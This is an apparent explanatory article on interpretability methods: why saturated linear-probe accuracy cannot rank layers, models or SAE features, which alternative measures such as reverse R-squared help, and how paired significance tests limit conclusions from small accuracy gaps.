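# Distinguishing neural representations when linear probe accuracy saturates

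## Linear probes, coarse targets and saturated accuracy

A linear probe is a linear classifier or linear regression trained on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training data, a linear rule can recover the property from the activations. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents and at which depth, and to rank layers or models. When the property is easy to predict, every candidate scores near the maximum, and the scores differ too little to rank them.

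Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found this in ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Doimo took 90,000 photographs from 300 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained two kinds of probe at a series of depths, one to identify the class and the other to distinguish animals from objects. Both improved steadily with depth at first, but the animals-versus-objects probe levelled off around layer 124, while the 300-class probe reached its best accuracy only after layer 151. A Vision Transformer, an image model with a different architecture, showed the same pattern, with the coarse probe levelling off around block 11 of 24 and the fine one around block 18.

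ResNet152's representations still changed substantially after layer 124. Doimo also grouped the images at each layer by finding regions of dense activations, without using the labels. At layer 142, most images fell into two large groups, one mainly of animals and one mainly of artifacts. By layer 145, smaller groups had split off, including arachnids, certain dogs and four-wheeled vehicles, and from layer 152 there was roughly one group per class. Throughout these changes, the accuracy of the animals-versus-objects probe stayed nearly flat. Doimo remarks that this kind of test can't distinguish between any of the layers from the point where accuracy levels off to the output.

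### Training and scoring a probe

Here, a representation means the activations that a network produces at one place for a given set of inputs. We write it as a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per activation. An image network produces a vector of activations for every position in the image, so the representation also depends on how we reduce these vectors to a single row. Doimo averaged each ResNet152 channel over all positions, and for the Vision Transformer kept only the special token that the model uses for classification.

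A feature set is any set of numerical variables computed for the same inputs, such as a layer's activations or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its latents are variables, one for each direction in the dictionary.

The linear probe under that name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared it to a thermometer placed at many points of a network at once. (Classifiers trained on word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses for words, are slightly older; Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to 2015.) For an input with activations $h$, the probe computes

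$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where the softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$, so as to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the probe gives the correct class a high probability. No training signal flows back into the network. The problem is also convex, which means that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. That matters for comparisons, since a difference between two scores should come from the features and not from a lucky training run.

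The score has to come from held-out data because, with enough features, a probe can fit almost any labels on its training set, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warn that its measurements would then be meaningless. They prefer the loss on a validation set, and they reduce the number of features by pooling over image positions or keeping a random subset. Doimo trained on five sixths of the photographs and reported accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on the remaining sixth.

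Linear probe accuracy can clearly separate early layers from late ones when the target is demanding. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet152, for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The validation error was 99% on the raw pixels and 31% after the last of the 16 residual blocks (the repeated units of the network), and it fell at every block but one.

Belinkov lists several interpretations of a good score in the literature: that the representation is of good quality for the property, that the information in it is readable, or that the information is extractable. Authors often use these terms without defining them. The safest and narrowest reading is that a linear rule fitted to this dataset can predict the labels. That rule may still rely on something other than the intended property. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that told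 three modes of reasoning apart with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, then traces the entire result to differences in task format. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the property, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

A researcher comparing features A and B makes the further inference that whichever predicts the property better also represents it better. Saturation undermines this inference in particular.

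### Coarse targets and saturation

A probe's target is the property it learns to predict. The target is coarse if it has few broad classes, like animals and objects, and fine if it splits them further, like Doimo's 300 classes. Accuracy is saturated when all the feature sets being compared score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Coarse targets saturate easily, but the number of classes is only a rough guide. A fine target can also saturate if the encoders are good enough and the photographs clean enough. Siméoni and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, probed nine large image encoders, which are models that turn a picture into a vector for other programs to use. On Flowers102, which has 102 kinds of flower, eight of the nine scored between 99.5% and 99.7%. Accuracy can also plateau well below 100% when some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025),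 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined sentences that a probe had called ungrammatical but that were labelled grammatical in CoLA, a standard set of grammaticality judgements, and concluded that the labels were wrong.

Saturation causes trouble in three kinds of comparison, and the stakes differ a little in each.

Doimo's plateau illustrates the case where the representations being compared are layers of one model. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) measured this case on a larger scale in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed the layers of 15 vision models, and the components inside each layer, on 18 datasets to find how much the best location improves on the usual choice, the final layer's output. Two of their models, each with 307 million parameters, show the contrast clearly.

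| Model | Dataset | Final layer (%) | Gain at best location (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| DINOv2 | Quickdraw | 59.6 | 8.4 |
| DINOv3 | CIFAR-10 | 98.8 | 0.1 |
| DINOv3 | Quickdraw | 61.0 | 7.0 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles, while Quickdraw has quick sketches in several hundred categories. The choice of layer and component hardly matters on CIFAR-10. Over all 18 datasets, the gain from choosing the best location rose with the difficulty of the dataset (a rank correlation of 0.87), partly because a score of 99.0% leaves only one point to gain. The gains are also upper bounds, since Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by its test accuracy. The table shows that accuracy on a saturated dataset can miss differences within a model that are clear on another dataset. It does not isolate the effect of coarseness, because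 sketches differ from photographs in more than the number of categories.

A tie between two models on a benchmark may affect which one someone adopts. DINOv2 and Web-DINO, two encoders that learned from images without labels, both score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in the results of Siméoni and colleagues, so anyone who saw only those scores would think the models were equally good. On a set of 200 bird species, however, DINOv2 scores 91.6% and Web-DINO 78.9%.

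Two checkpoints from one model's training also count as two models here, and probe accuracy on language models saturates early in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a probe to separate morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") over the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. By step 4,000, accuracy averaged over all 16 layers was about 95%, and it stayed there through step 36,000.

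Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found that probe accuracy saturated at an even higher level in a model for computer code. The probes classified whether a piece of Python syntax was serving its grammatical function or only appearing as a word, for example in a comment. Median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last, some two trillion tokens of text later. Probe accuracy therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, but it could not put the trained checkpoints in order.

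The remaining comparison is between two feature sets from the same activations, either an SAE's latents and the raw activations or the latents of two different SAEs. Neither set can contain information about the input that the activations lack, so the sets can differ only in which of that information they keep and how accessible it is. Kantamneni and colleagues probed eight SAE designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and saw only a slight upward trend in scores from older to newer designs, with a lot of variation between datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new design clearly beat its baselines on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a standard test suite, but only marginally on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. A small average margin can arise because saturated datasets dilute real gaps on the others, or because the SAEs are about equally good for these properties,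 and we can't tell which from the average alone.

### Variance between and within classes

To say what a coarse probe leaves out, it helps to split the variance of a representation in two. Let $x_i$ be the row for input $i$, out of $n$ inputs, and let class $k$ have $n_k$ members. Write $\mu_k$ for the average row of class $k$ and $\mu$ for the average of all rows. Then

$$V_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k\,\lVert \mu_k - \mu\rVert^2, \qquad V_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k\rVert^2.$$

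$V_B$ is the between-class variance, which comes from differences between the class averages. $V_W$ is the within-class variance, which remains after subtracting each class's average from its members. Every deviation $x_i - \mu$ is the sum of $\mu_k - \mu$ and $x_i - \mu_k$. The second term averages to zero within each class, so the cross terms cancel and $V_B$ and $V_W$ add up to the total variance.

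The matrix $X$ splits the same way. Once the overall average is removed, $X$ is the sum of a matrix that repeats the centred class average for every member of the class and a matrix of individual residuals. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the split in this form for classes of equal size.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes between-class variance as signal and within-class variance as noise. This is reasonable for a network trained only to name those classes, but misleading when the classes are coarser than the distinctions the network represents. If the classes are animals and objects, everything that distinguishes a spider from a dog counts as within-class variance, and this structure was still developing in ResNet152 after layer 124.

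Representations with perfect probe scores can still differ in how much of their variance the target explains. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show this for regression in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. Their target is a pair of continuous coordinates, and the fraction of feature variance that the coordinates explain linearly corresponds to the between-class share. They trained two versions of a small network that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Probes recovered the coordinates perfectly from both ($R^2$ of 1.000), but the coordinates explained 99% of the feature variance in one network and 78% in the other.

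### Two feature sets that tie

In that simulation, the difference was visible in the variance shares. Later sections try out each measure in turn on a smaller example, where even the variance shares don't show the difference.

Every input has a class $c$, a subclass $s$ and a background $t$. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other two. One can think of $c$ as animal or object, of $s$ as a split inside each (cat or dog, car or boat), and of $t$ as indoors or outdoors. The two feature sets are

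$$A = (3c,\; s), \qquad B = (3c,\; t).$$

They take these values for inputs with $c = +1$. For inputs with $c = -1$, the first coordinate is −3 and the others are the same.

| $s$ | $t$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

A linear probe can predict $c$ from the sign of the first coordinate alone, so it scores 100% on both $A$ and $B$. In both, the class averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the overall average is (0, 0), so $V_B = 9$. Every input differs from its class average by exactly 1, in the second coordinate, so $V_W = 1$. Therefore, 9 of the 10 units of variance lie between the classes in both representations.

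The remaining unit records only the subclass in $A$ and only the background in $B$. A scatter plot would not reveal this, even with the points coloured by class, because both feature sets occupy the same four points equally often. They differ only in which inputs they place at each point. $A$ and $B$ put an input at the same point when $s = t$, which is true of half the inputs.

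## Why equal accuracy leaves the representation undetermined

$A$ and $B$ get the same probe accuracy even though they record different facts about the input. Four general arguments suggest that such ties should be common. They rest on different assumptions, and some are no longer convincing when the probe is tested on held-out data or must be linear, so which ones apply depends on the comparison.

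### Only the side of the boundary counts

A linear probe for two classes places a flat boundary in the space of activations, and its accuracy is the share of inputs on the correct side. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far an input lies from the boundary or on its position along the boundary. In $A$ and $B$, the boundary for $c$ is the line where the first coordinate is zero, so the second coordinate could take any value without changing the probe's accuracy.

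Accuracy also stays the same under any invertible linear map. Suppose that two feature sets are related by $h' = Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. For every probe with weights $W$ on $h$, there is a probe with weights $WM^{-1}$ on $h'$ that gives identical outputs:

$$WM^{-1}h' + b = WM^{-1}Mh + b = Wh + b.$$

The two representations therefore have the same best attainable accuracy on every target, coarse or fine, but their geometry can differ greatly. Dividing the first coordinate of $A$ by 30 gives $(0.1c,\; s)$. A probe for $c$ still scores 100%, but the between-class variance falls from 9 to 0.01, which takes it from 90% of the total variance to about 1%.

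No linear map turns $A$ into $B$, because $c$ and $t$ carry no information about $s$. A probe for $s$ would score 100% on $A$ and 50% on $B$. Two representations with equal probe accuracy on one target can therefore differ in content, which a probe for another target would detect, or in geometry in a way that no linear probe will detect.

The invariance under linear maps assumes that the probe has no regularisation. Even then, many boundaries may fit the training set perfectly, and which one the optimiser finds can depend on the scale of the features, so held-out scores may differ a little. Many probes penalise large weights, which disadvantages low-variance features because they need large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues saw this effect when they compared the image encoder DINOv3 with an untrained copy, whose features had far less variance. They scored each encoder by the forward $R^2$,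 the share of the target's variance that a linear probe explains. With a fixed penalty, the trained encoder scored 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the apparent gap came from the fixed penalty.

In real networks, activations can vary substantially along directions that a probe ignores. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that probes for arithmetic concepts in three language models succeeded in 1,445 of 1,620 cases. For addition problems, the largest variance along any direction outside the probes' subspace was still 6 to 8 times the noise level on average.

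### With enough dimensions, almost any labelling is separable

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear boundary can reproduce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates the theorem. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that every subset of at most $d$ points is linearly independent. Of the $2^n$ ways to split them into two classes, a boundary through the origin can produce exactly

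$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains that an offset gives a probe one extra dimension, since we can append a constant 1 to every point. The four distinct points of $A$ therefore give $n = 4$ and $d = 3$, and by the formula the probe can separate $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The other two are the XOR labellings, which put opposite corners of the rectangle in the same class, so the label depends on whether $c$ and $s$ agree.

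When $n \le d$, the sum includes every term, so all $2^n$ labellings are separable. At $n = 2d$, exactly half are separable. In high dimensions, this fraction drops abruptly around $n = 2d$, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives $2d$ points as the threshold beyond which a random labelling is almost never separable.

Probing datasets often fall below this threshold. The comments on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describe probes trained on about 2,400 statements, each represented by 5,120 activations from the language model LLaMA-2-13B. If these activation vectors are in general position, a linear probe can fit every labelling of them, including meaningless ones.

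The theorem only concerns the points that the probe has to fit, so it mostly does not apply to scores on held-out data. A control task measures how much the probe can memorise by giving it random labels. Held-out scores can also mislead. Some probes in the LLaMA experiment scored below 50% on a two-way choice, probably because the dataset was small and balanced. If statements about India happened to be mostly true in the training set, they had to be mostly false in the held-out set, so a probe that relied on the word "India" did worse than guessing.

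Cover's theorem can't explain a tie at 99% accuracy on a large held-out set, because a probe can score that high on new inputs only if the labels follow a rule it can learn from the training data.

### An unrestricted probe cannot rank lossless encoders

Suppose that data is unlimited and the probe can be any function at all. In that case, nearly everything ties. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the idea that probing estimates the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

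$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. The cross-entropy of any probe is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Better probes give tighter bounds. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex, which goes against the usual advice to keep probes simple.

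They then assume that the encoder never gives two inputs the same representation. Write $S$ for the sentence and $R(S)$ for its representation. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to data can't add information about anything else. Going from the sentence to the representation and back again therefore gives

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R(S)) \ge I(T;R^{-1}(R(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about the label as the raw sentence does, and so does the output of every other lossless encoder. A perfect probe would score the same on all of them, for any target.

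In 2020, it was plausible to assume that BERT, the language encoder that Pimentel and colleagues studied, gives each input a unique representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved uniqueness for decoder-only transformers, a different class that is now more common. With random starting weights and standard gradient training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final state at the last token. The proof requires smooth components, and rounding the activations to a few levels, for example, can still cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding a collision, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer.

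An unrestricted probe could reconstruct the text, ignore everything the network had computed, and solve the task from scratch. Its success would then be evidence about the text and the probe rather than the network.

The result doesn't cover every comparison, because an SAE usually discards part of the activations, and so does averaging over image positions. $A$ and $B$ each lose a variable but keep one bit of information about $c$, so their mutual information with $c$ is also equal.

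Actual probes never extract all the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues trained multi-layer probes to identify parts of speech in 11 languages, using either BERT or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The estimated information was higher for BERT in five languages and lower in the other six, although in theory a representation that takes context into account can't contain less. The probes had failed to extract all of it from a finite dataset. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason for future work to measure how easy the information is to extract.

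*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with its plans but are useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. If we count only the information that a limited family of predictors can use, decryption creates information, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result by limiting the data available to the probe. Codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, also reflects how hard the labels are to extract.

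The same problem arises in work that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if the map between them can take any form. In its experiments, even randomly initialised networks aligned almost perfectly. One way to avoid this is to restrict the map to linear functions, which is the usual choice for probes.

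### Random features also allow linear readout

A linear probe can't reconstruct a sentence or break a cipher, but it can approximate many properties of the input with a weighted sum of the network's activations, provided they include enough varied nonlinear functions of the input. The network need not have learned any of those functions.

Kutluozen and colleagues give a version of this result that follows from the classical theory of random features. Suppose that we can write a property as an average over infinitely many random functions of the input, each with its own weight. If we draw only $d$ of these functions and average them with the same weights, we get an estimate of the property that is linear in the $d$ features. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, like that of any sample average. For $k$ properties, there is a linear readout with total squared error at most $\epsilon$,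 with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once

$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2 N^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

$K$ limits the size of the random functions, and $N$ limits how complicated the properties are relative to those functions. Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of features required, and doubling $N$ quadruples it.

The theorem assumes that the property is smooth enough for $N$ to be modest, and it guarantees only that a good readout exists. A probe still needs enough examples to find it. Experiments must determine whether encoders with several hundred features are wide enough for the effect to matter, and the answer varies a good deal between properties.

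*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that training a graph transformer to propose molecules made almost no difference to how well linear probes could predict chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from its activations. An untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could propose useful molecules that chemists can synthesise, an important difference that the probes missed.

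### How much of the variance a property explains

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the argument about random features in a simulation where they knew the correct answer. The simulation included the two trained networks mentioned earlier, whose target was a pair of coordinates, and untrained networks with random weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues drew each pair of coordinates uniformly from a square and passed it through 256 fixed random cosine functions, so that no network received the coordinates directly. A two-layer network then turned the 256 values into features, with widths from 4 to 1,024. The trained networks learned to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay. For each network, they fitted a linear probe from the features to the coordinates on 8,000 points and tested it on 2,000 others.

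For the random networks, the forward $R^2$ rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, the forward $R^2$ no longer distinguished a network that had learned the coordinates from one that had learned nothing.

To separate them, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the regression in the other direction. Let $z$ stand for the factors of interest (here the two coordinates) and $\hat{x}(z)$ for the best linear prediction of the feature vector $x$ from $z$. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of feature variance that this prediction explains:

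$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}x\rVert^2}.$$

When the factors are class labels, with one indicator per class, the best prediction is the class average, so the reverse $R^2$ equals the between-class share of the variance, $V_B / (V_B + V_W)$.

A few factors can't explain all the variance of a representation that spreads over hundreds of directions, so the score has a ceiling. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance in descending order. A linear image of $r$ independent factors occupies at most $r$ dimensions, and no $r$ dimensions hold more variance than the first $r$ components. Therefore

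$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Dividing the reverse $R^2$ by $C_r$ shows how much of the attainable share the factors take.

Spectral concentration measures how well these factors linearly explain the leading components, regardless of each component's size. It is the reverse $R^2$ of the first $r$ components after each is rescaled to unit variance. This equals the fraction of a component's variance that is linear in the factors, averaged over the $r$ components.

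At width 1,024, the simulation gave these values.

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.00 | about 1 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | 0.80 | about 1 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Weight decay probably had this effect because reading a coordinate from a low-variance direction takes a large readout weight, which weight decay penalizes. The network was still nonlinear. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and the 2,000 test points fell into 1,988 different regions on average.

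The raw reverse $R^2$ separates the three networks clearly, but the adjusted measures separate them less well. The random network reaches roughly four fifths of its low ceiling, and its spectral concentration isn't far below that of the trained networks at this width, though it was only 0.31 at a width of 64. So the simulation mainly supports reporting the variance share next to the probe score, and gives weaker support to any one way of adjusting that share.

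$A$ and $B$ are harder to tell apart because, for the factor $c$, both have a reverse $R^2$ of 0.9, a ceiling of 0.9 and a spectral concentration of 1. These diagnostics measure how much of a representation a chosen factor takes up, so they don't show what makes up the rest unless that is also tested as a factor. With $s$ as the factor, the reverse $R^2$ is 0.1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$.

### Results on pretrained vision models

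Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measures to pretrained image encoders. Their main dataset, SVG-World, consists of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, and the factors are the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. 3D Shapes contains renderings of a single object, and CelebA contains photographs of faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained encoder first, then for the same architecture with random weights.

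| Images | Encoder | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| SVG-World | DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| SVG-World | DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| CelebA | DINOv3 base | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 base | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |

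On SVG-World, pretraining raised the reverse $R^2$ for all six vision transformers tested, by 0.145 to 0.235. Spectral concentration was at least five times higher than with random weights. Yet the positions took up only about a third of the possible maximum, so the encoders are far from organising their features mainly around position.

The DINOv3 models also show that the forward and reverse scores can rank representations in opposite orders. From the small model to the large one, the probe predicted the positions better, but the positions explained less of the variance. This is hardly a defect in the large model, since a general-purpose encoder represents many things besides the positions, and a larger one can represent more of them.

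The 3D Shapes result is the biggest problem for using the reverse $R^2$ as a tie-breaker. The forward scores tie at 0.96, but the reverse score is much higher for the network with random weights than for the pretrained encoder. This seems to be because the images are simple. Each shows one object against a plain background, and the factors explain 84% of the variance in the raw pixels, so a network that stays close to its input gets a high reverse score without learning anything. The comparison also depends on how the factors are coded. When Kutluozen and colleagues coded every factor, including hues, as a simple rank, the pretrained encoder scored slightly higher.

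In a further test, a probe trained on scenes drawn in one style predicted positions in scenes drawn in another. With the change of style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for its untrained copy. The gap between them remained, which suggests that pretraining had produced directions for position that don't depend much on the drawing style. This pattern didn't hold for the encoder CLIP, whose untrained version transferred almost as well as the trained one.

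Kutluozen and colleagues treat a high score on the diagnostics as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a representation is mostly a linear image of the chosen factors. Because the measures weight everything by variance, they also undervalue factors that a network stores in sparse or low-variance directions.

A faithful but curved code also scores low. Suppose that a representation stores an angle $\theta$, spread evenly from 0 to $2\pi$, as the point $(\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta)$ on a circle. It encodes the angle perfectly and contains nothing else, yet a linear function of $\theta$ explains only $3/\pi^2$ of its variance, or about 30%. With $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as the factors, the score is 100%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circular representations of weekdays and months among the known exceptions to linear coding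 in language models.

### The best-fitting model is often the wrong one

The simulation with random features shows that very different networks can score equally on a probe. Even when scores differ slightly, the higher-scoring model may not have the right representation. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using data whose origin they knew.

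Their setting was the comparison of vision models with human judgement. In the THINGS dataset, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. To predict these choices from a model, Avitan and Golan multiplied its activations by a fitted matrix $W$ and defined the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = (x_i W)(x_j W)^\top.$$

An image is likely to be the odd one out when the other two are similar. With a full matrix $W$, several of the 20 models came close to the best accuracy that the variability of human answers allows, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

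Avitan and Golan then replaced the human participants with models. They fitted each of the 20 models to 4.5 million human choices, adjusted its randomness to match human variability, and used it to generate artificial choices. They then refitted all 20 models from scratch to those artificial choices, including the model that had generated them, and selected the one that best predicted held-out choices on new images. If the method works, it should select the model that generated the data.

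With a few thousand choices, the correct model fit best in less than 20% of simulations, and with 100,000 it still fit best in less than half. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the fits contained information about the source. But even with 4.2 million choices, a researcher who trusted the best-fitting model would have been wrong in more than one simulation in five.

Avitan and Golan cut every model to 500 principal components and recovery did not improve, so the number of fitted weights wasn't the cause of the errors. The errors were also systematic: a CLIP ResNet-50 was repeatedly selected as the best model for data that came from other models. Recovery was worse when fitting $W$ had greatly changed the distances between images in the source model, and when the fitted representation of the source spread its variance over many dimensions. This is expected, because $W$ can stretch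 and shrink directions until originally different representations make similar predictions.

Less flexible fits, such as one weight per feature, made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. A similarity score such as CKA requires no fitting.

This result may not carry over exactly to probes. The data were noisy three-way choices, while a probe usually gets clean labels, and the exact percentages depend on the 20 candidates. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, recovery levelled off near 70%. However, the correct model was always among their candidates, which made the test easier than a comparison with human brains or behaviour, where the correct model is never included.

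### When a linear readout is informative

Linear probes can still be useful. Their defenders can reply that a linear probe is informative because it can compute so little. If a property is hard to compute from the input, and a weighted sum of simple input features couldn't produce it, then the network must have done most of the computation.

Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but combining these is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from the two variables. A more powerful probe could have computed it, which would have hidden the fact that the network stores ownership in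 a more accessible form than colour.

This defence needs evidence that the property was hard to compute, and an untrained network is the natural baseline. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test, which compares a probe's score on the trained model with its scores on randomly reinitialised copies. In the small language model Pythia-160M, probes on the trained layers predicted the latitude and longitude of place names only slightly better than this baseline.

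Other properties are much easier to decode after training. The untrained DINOv3 base model gave a forward $R^2$ of 0.17 for the positions of the small animals in SVG-World, compared with 0.87 after pretraining, and a clear gap remained when cross-validation chose the penalty. Wilam's probes for Python syntax also did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one. In such cases we can learn something from the probe about what training accomplished.

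Even then, the network may not have computed the property for any purpose. The LessWrong post on XORs reports that linear probes could read the XOR of two unrelated features, such as the name at the start of a statement and the presence of the word "not". The post's author could see no use for these combinations. One commenter suggested that they arise by accident, because a network computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Another commenter tried a similar experiment and got at most 75% accuracy. A probe can reach that by computing "either or both" instead of the XOR, so it's unclear how general the effect is. Finding out whether a model uses a property that a probe can read requires intervening on its activations.

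The defence also works better for assessing one representation than for choosing between two that tie. An accuracy of 99% against an untrained baseline of 65% is good evidence that training made the property linearly accessible. If two trained feature sets both score 99%, the evidence is equally good for both and gives no reason to prefer either.

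## How small a difference a probing score can resolve

Suppose linear probes on two feature sets score 99.0% and 99.3% on the same 1,000 test items, making 10 and 7 errors. Only the items on which exactly one probe fails help show which probe is better. If the probes never fail on the same item, there are 17 such items. Two equally good probes would each be equally likely to fail on any of these, and would split them at least as unevenly as 10 to 7 about 63% of the time (p = 0.63). If the higher-scoring probe fails only on items that the other also gets wrong, the split is 3 to 0 and p is 0.25. However the errors overlap, these scores give no good reason to prefer either feature set.

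This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same data. If only the first probe is right on $n_{10}$ items and only the second on $n_{01}$, the usual approximation is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}},$$

which must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Here it is 9/17, or about 0.5. The exact version is safer when errors are few, and it implies a hard limit. Five disagreements that all favour one probe give p = 0.0625, so significance takes at least six. A probe that makes five errors on 1,000 items therefore can't be significantly worse than any rival, even a perfect one.

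### Sampling error and paired tests

A probe's score varies with the sample of test items. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent items, the typical size of this variation, the standard error, is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. On 1,000 items it is 1.6 points at 50% accuracy and 0.31 points at 99%. The standard error shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. A probe expected to make 10 errors will typically make between 7 and 13, so another probe has to avoid a large share of those errors before the improvement can be distinguished from sampling variation.

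For the gap between two probes, let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the first is right on an item and $p_{01}$ the probability that only the second is. The gap is $\Delta = p_{10} - p_{01}$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{p_{10} + p_{01} - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

The error in a paired comparison shrinks as the probes agree on more items. An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from different items, so it doesn't benefit from this agreement. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two language models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them, but by only about 8 for a paired test.

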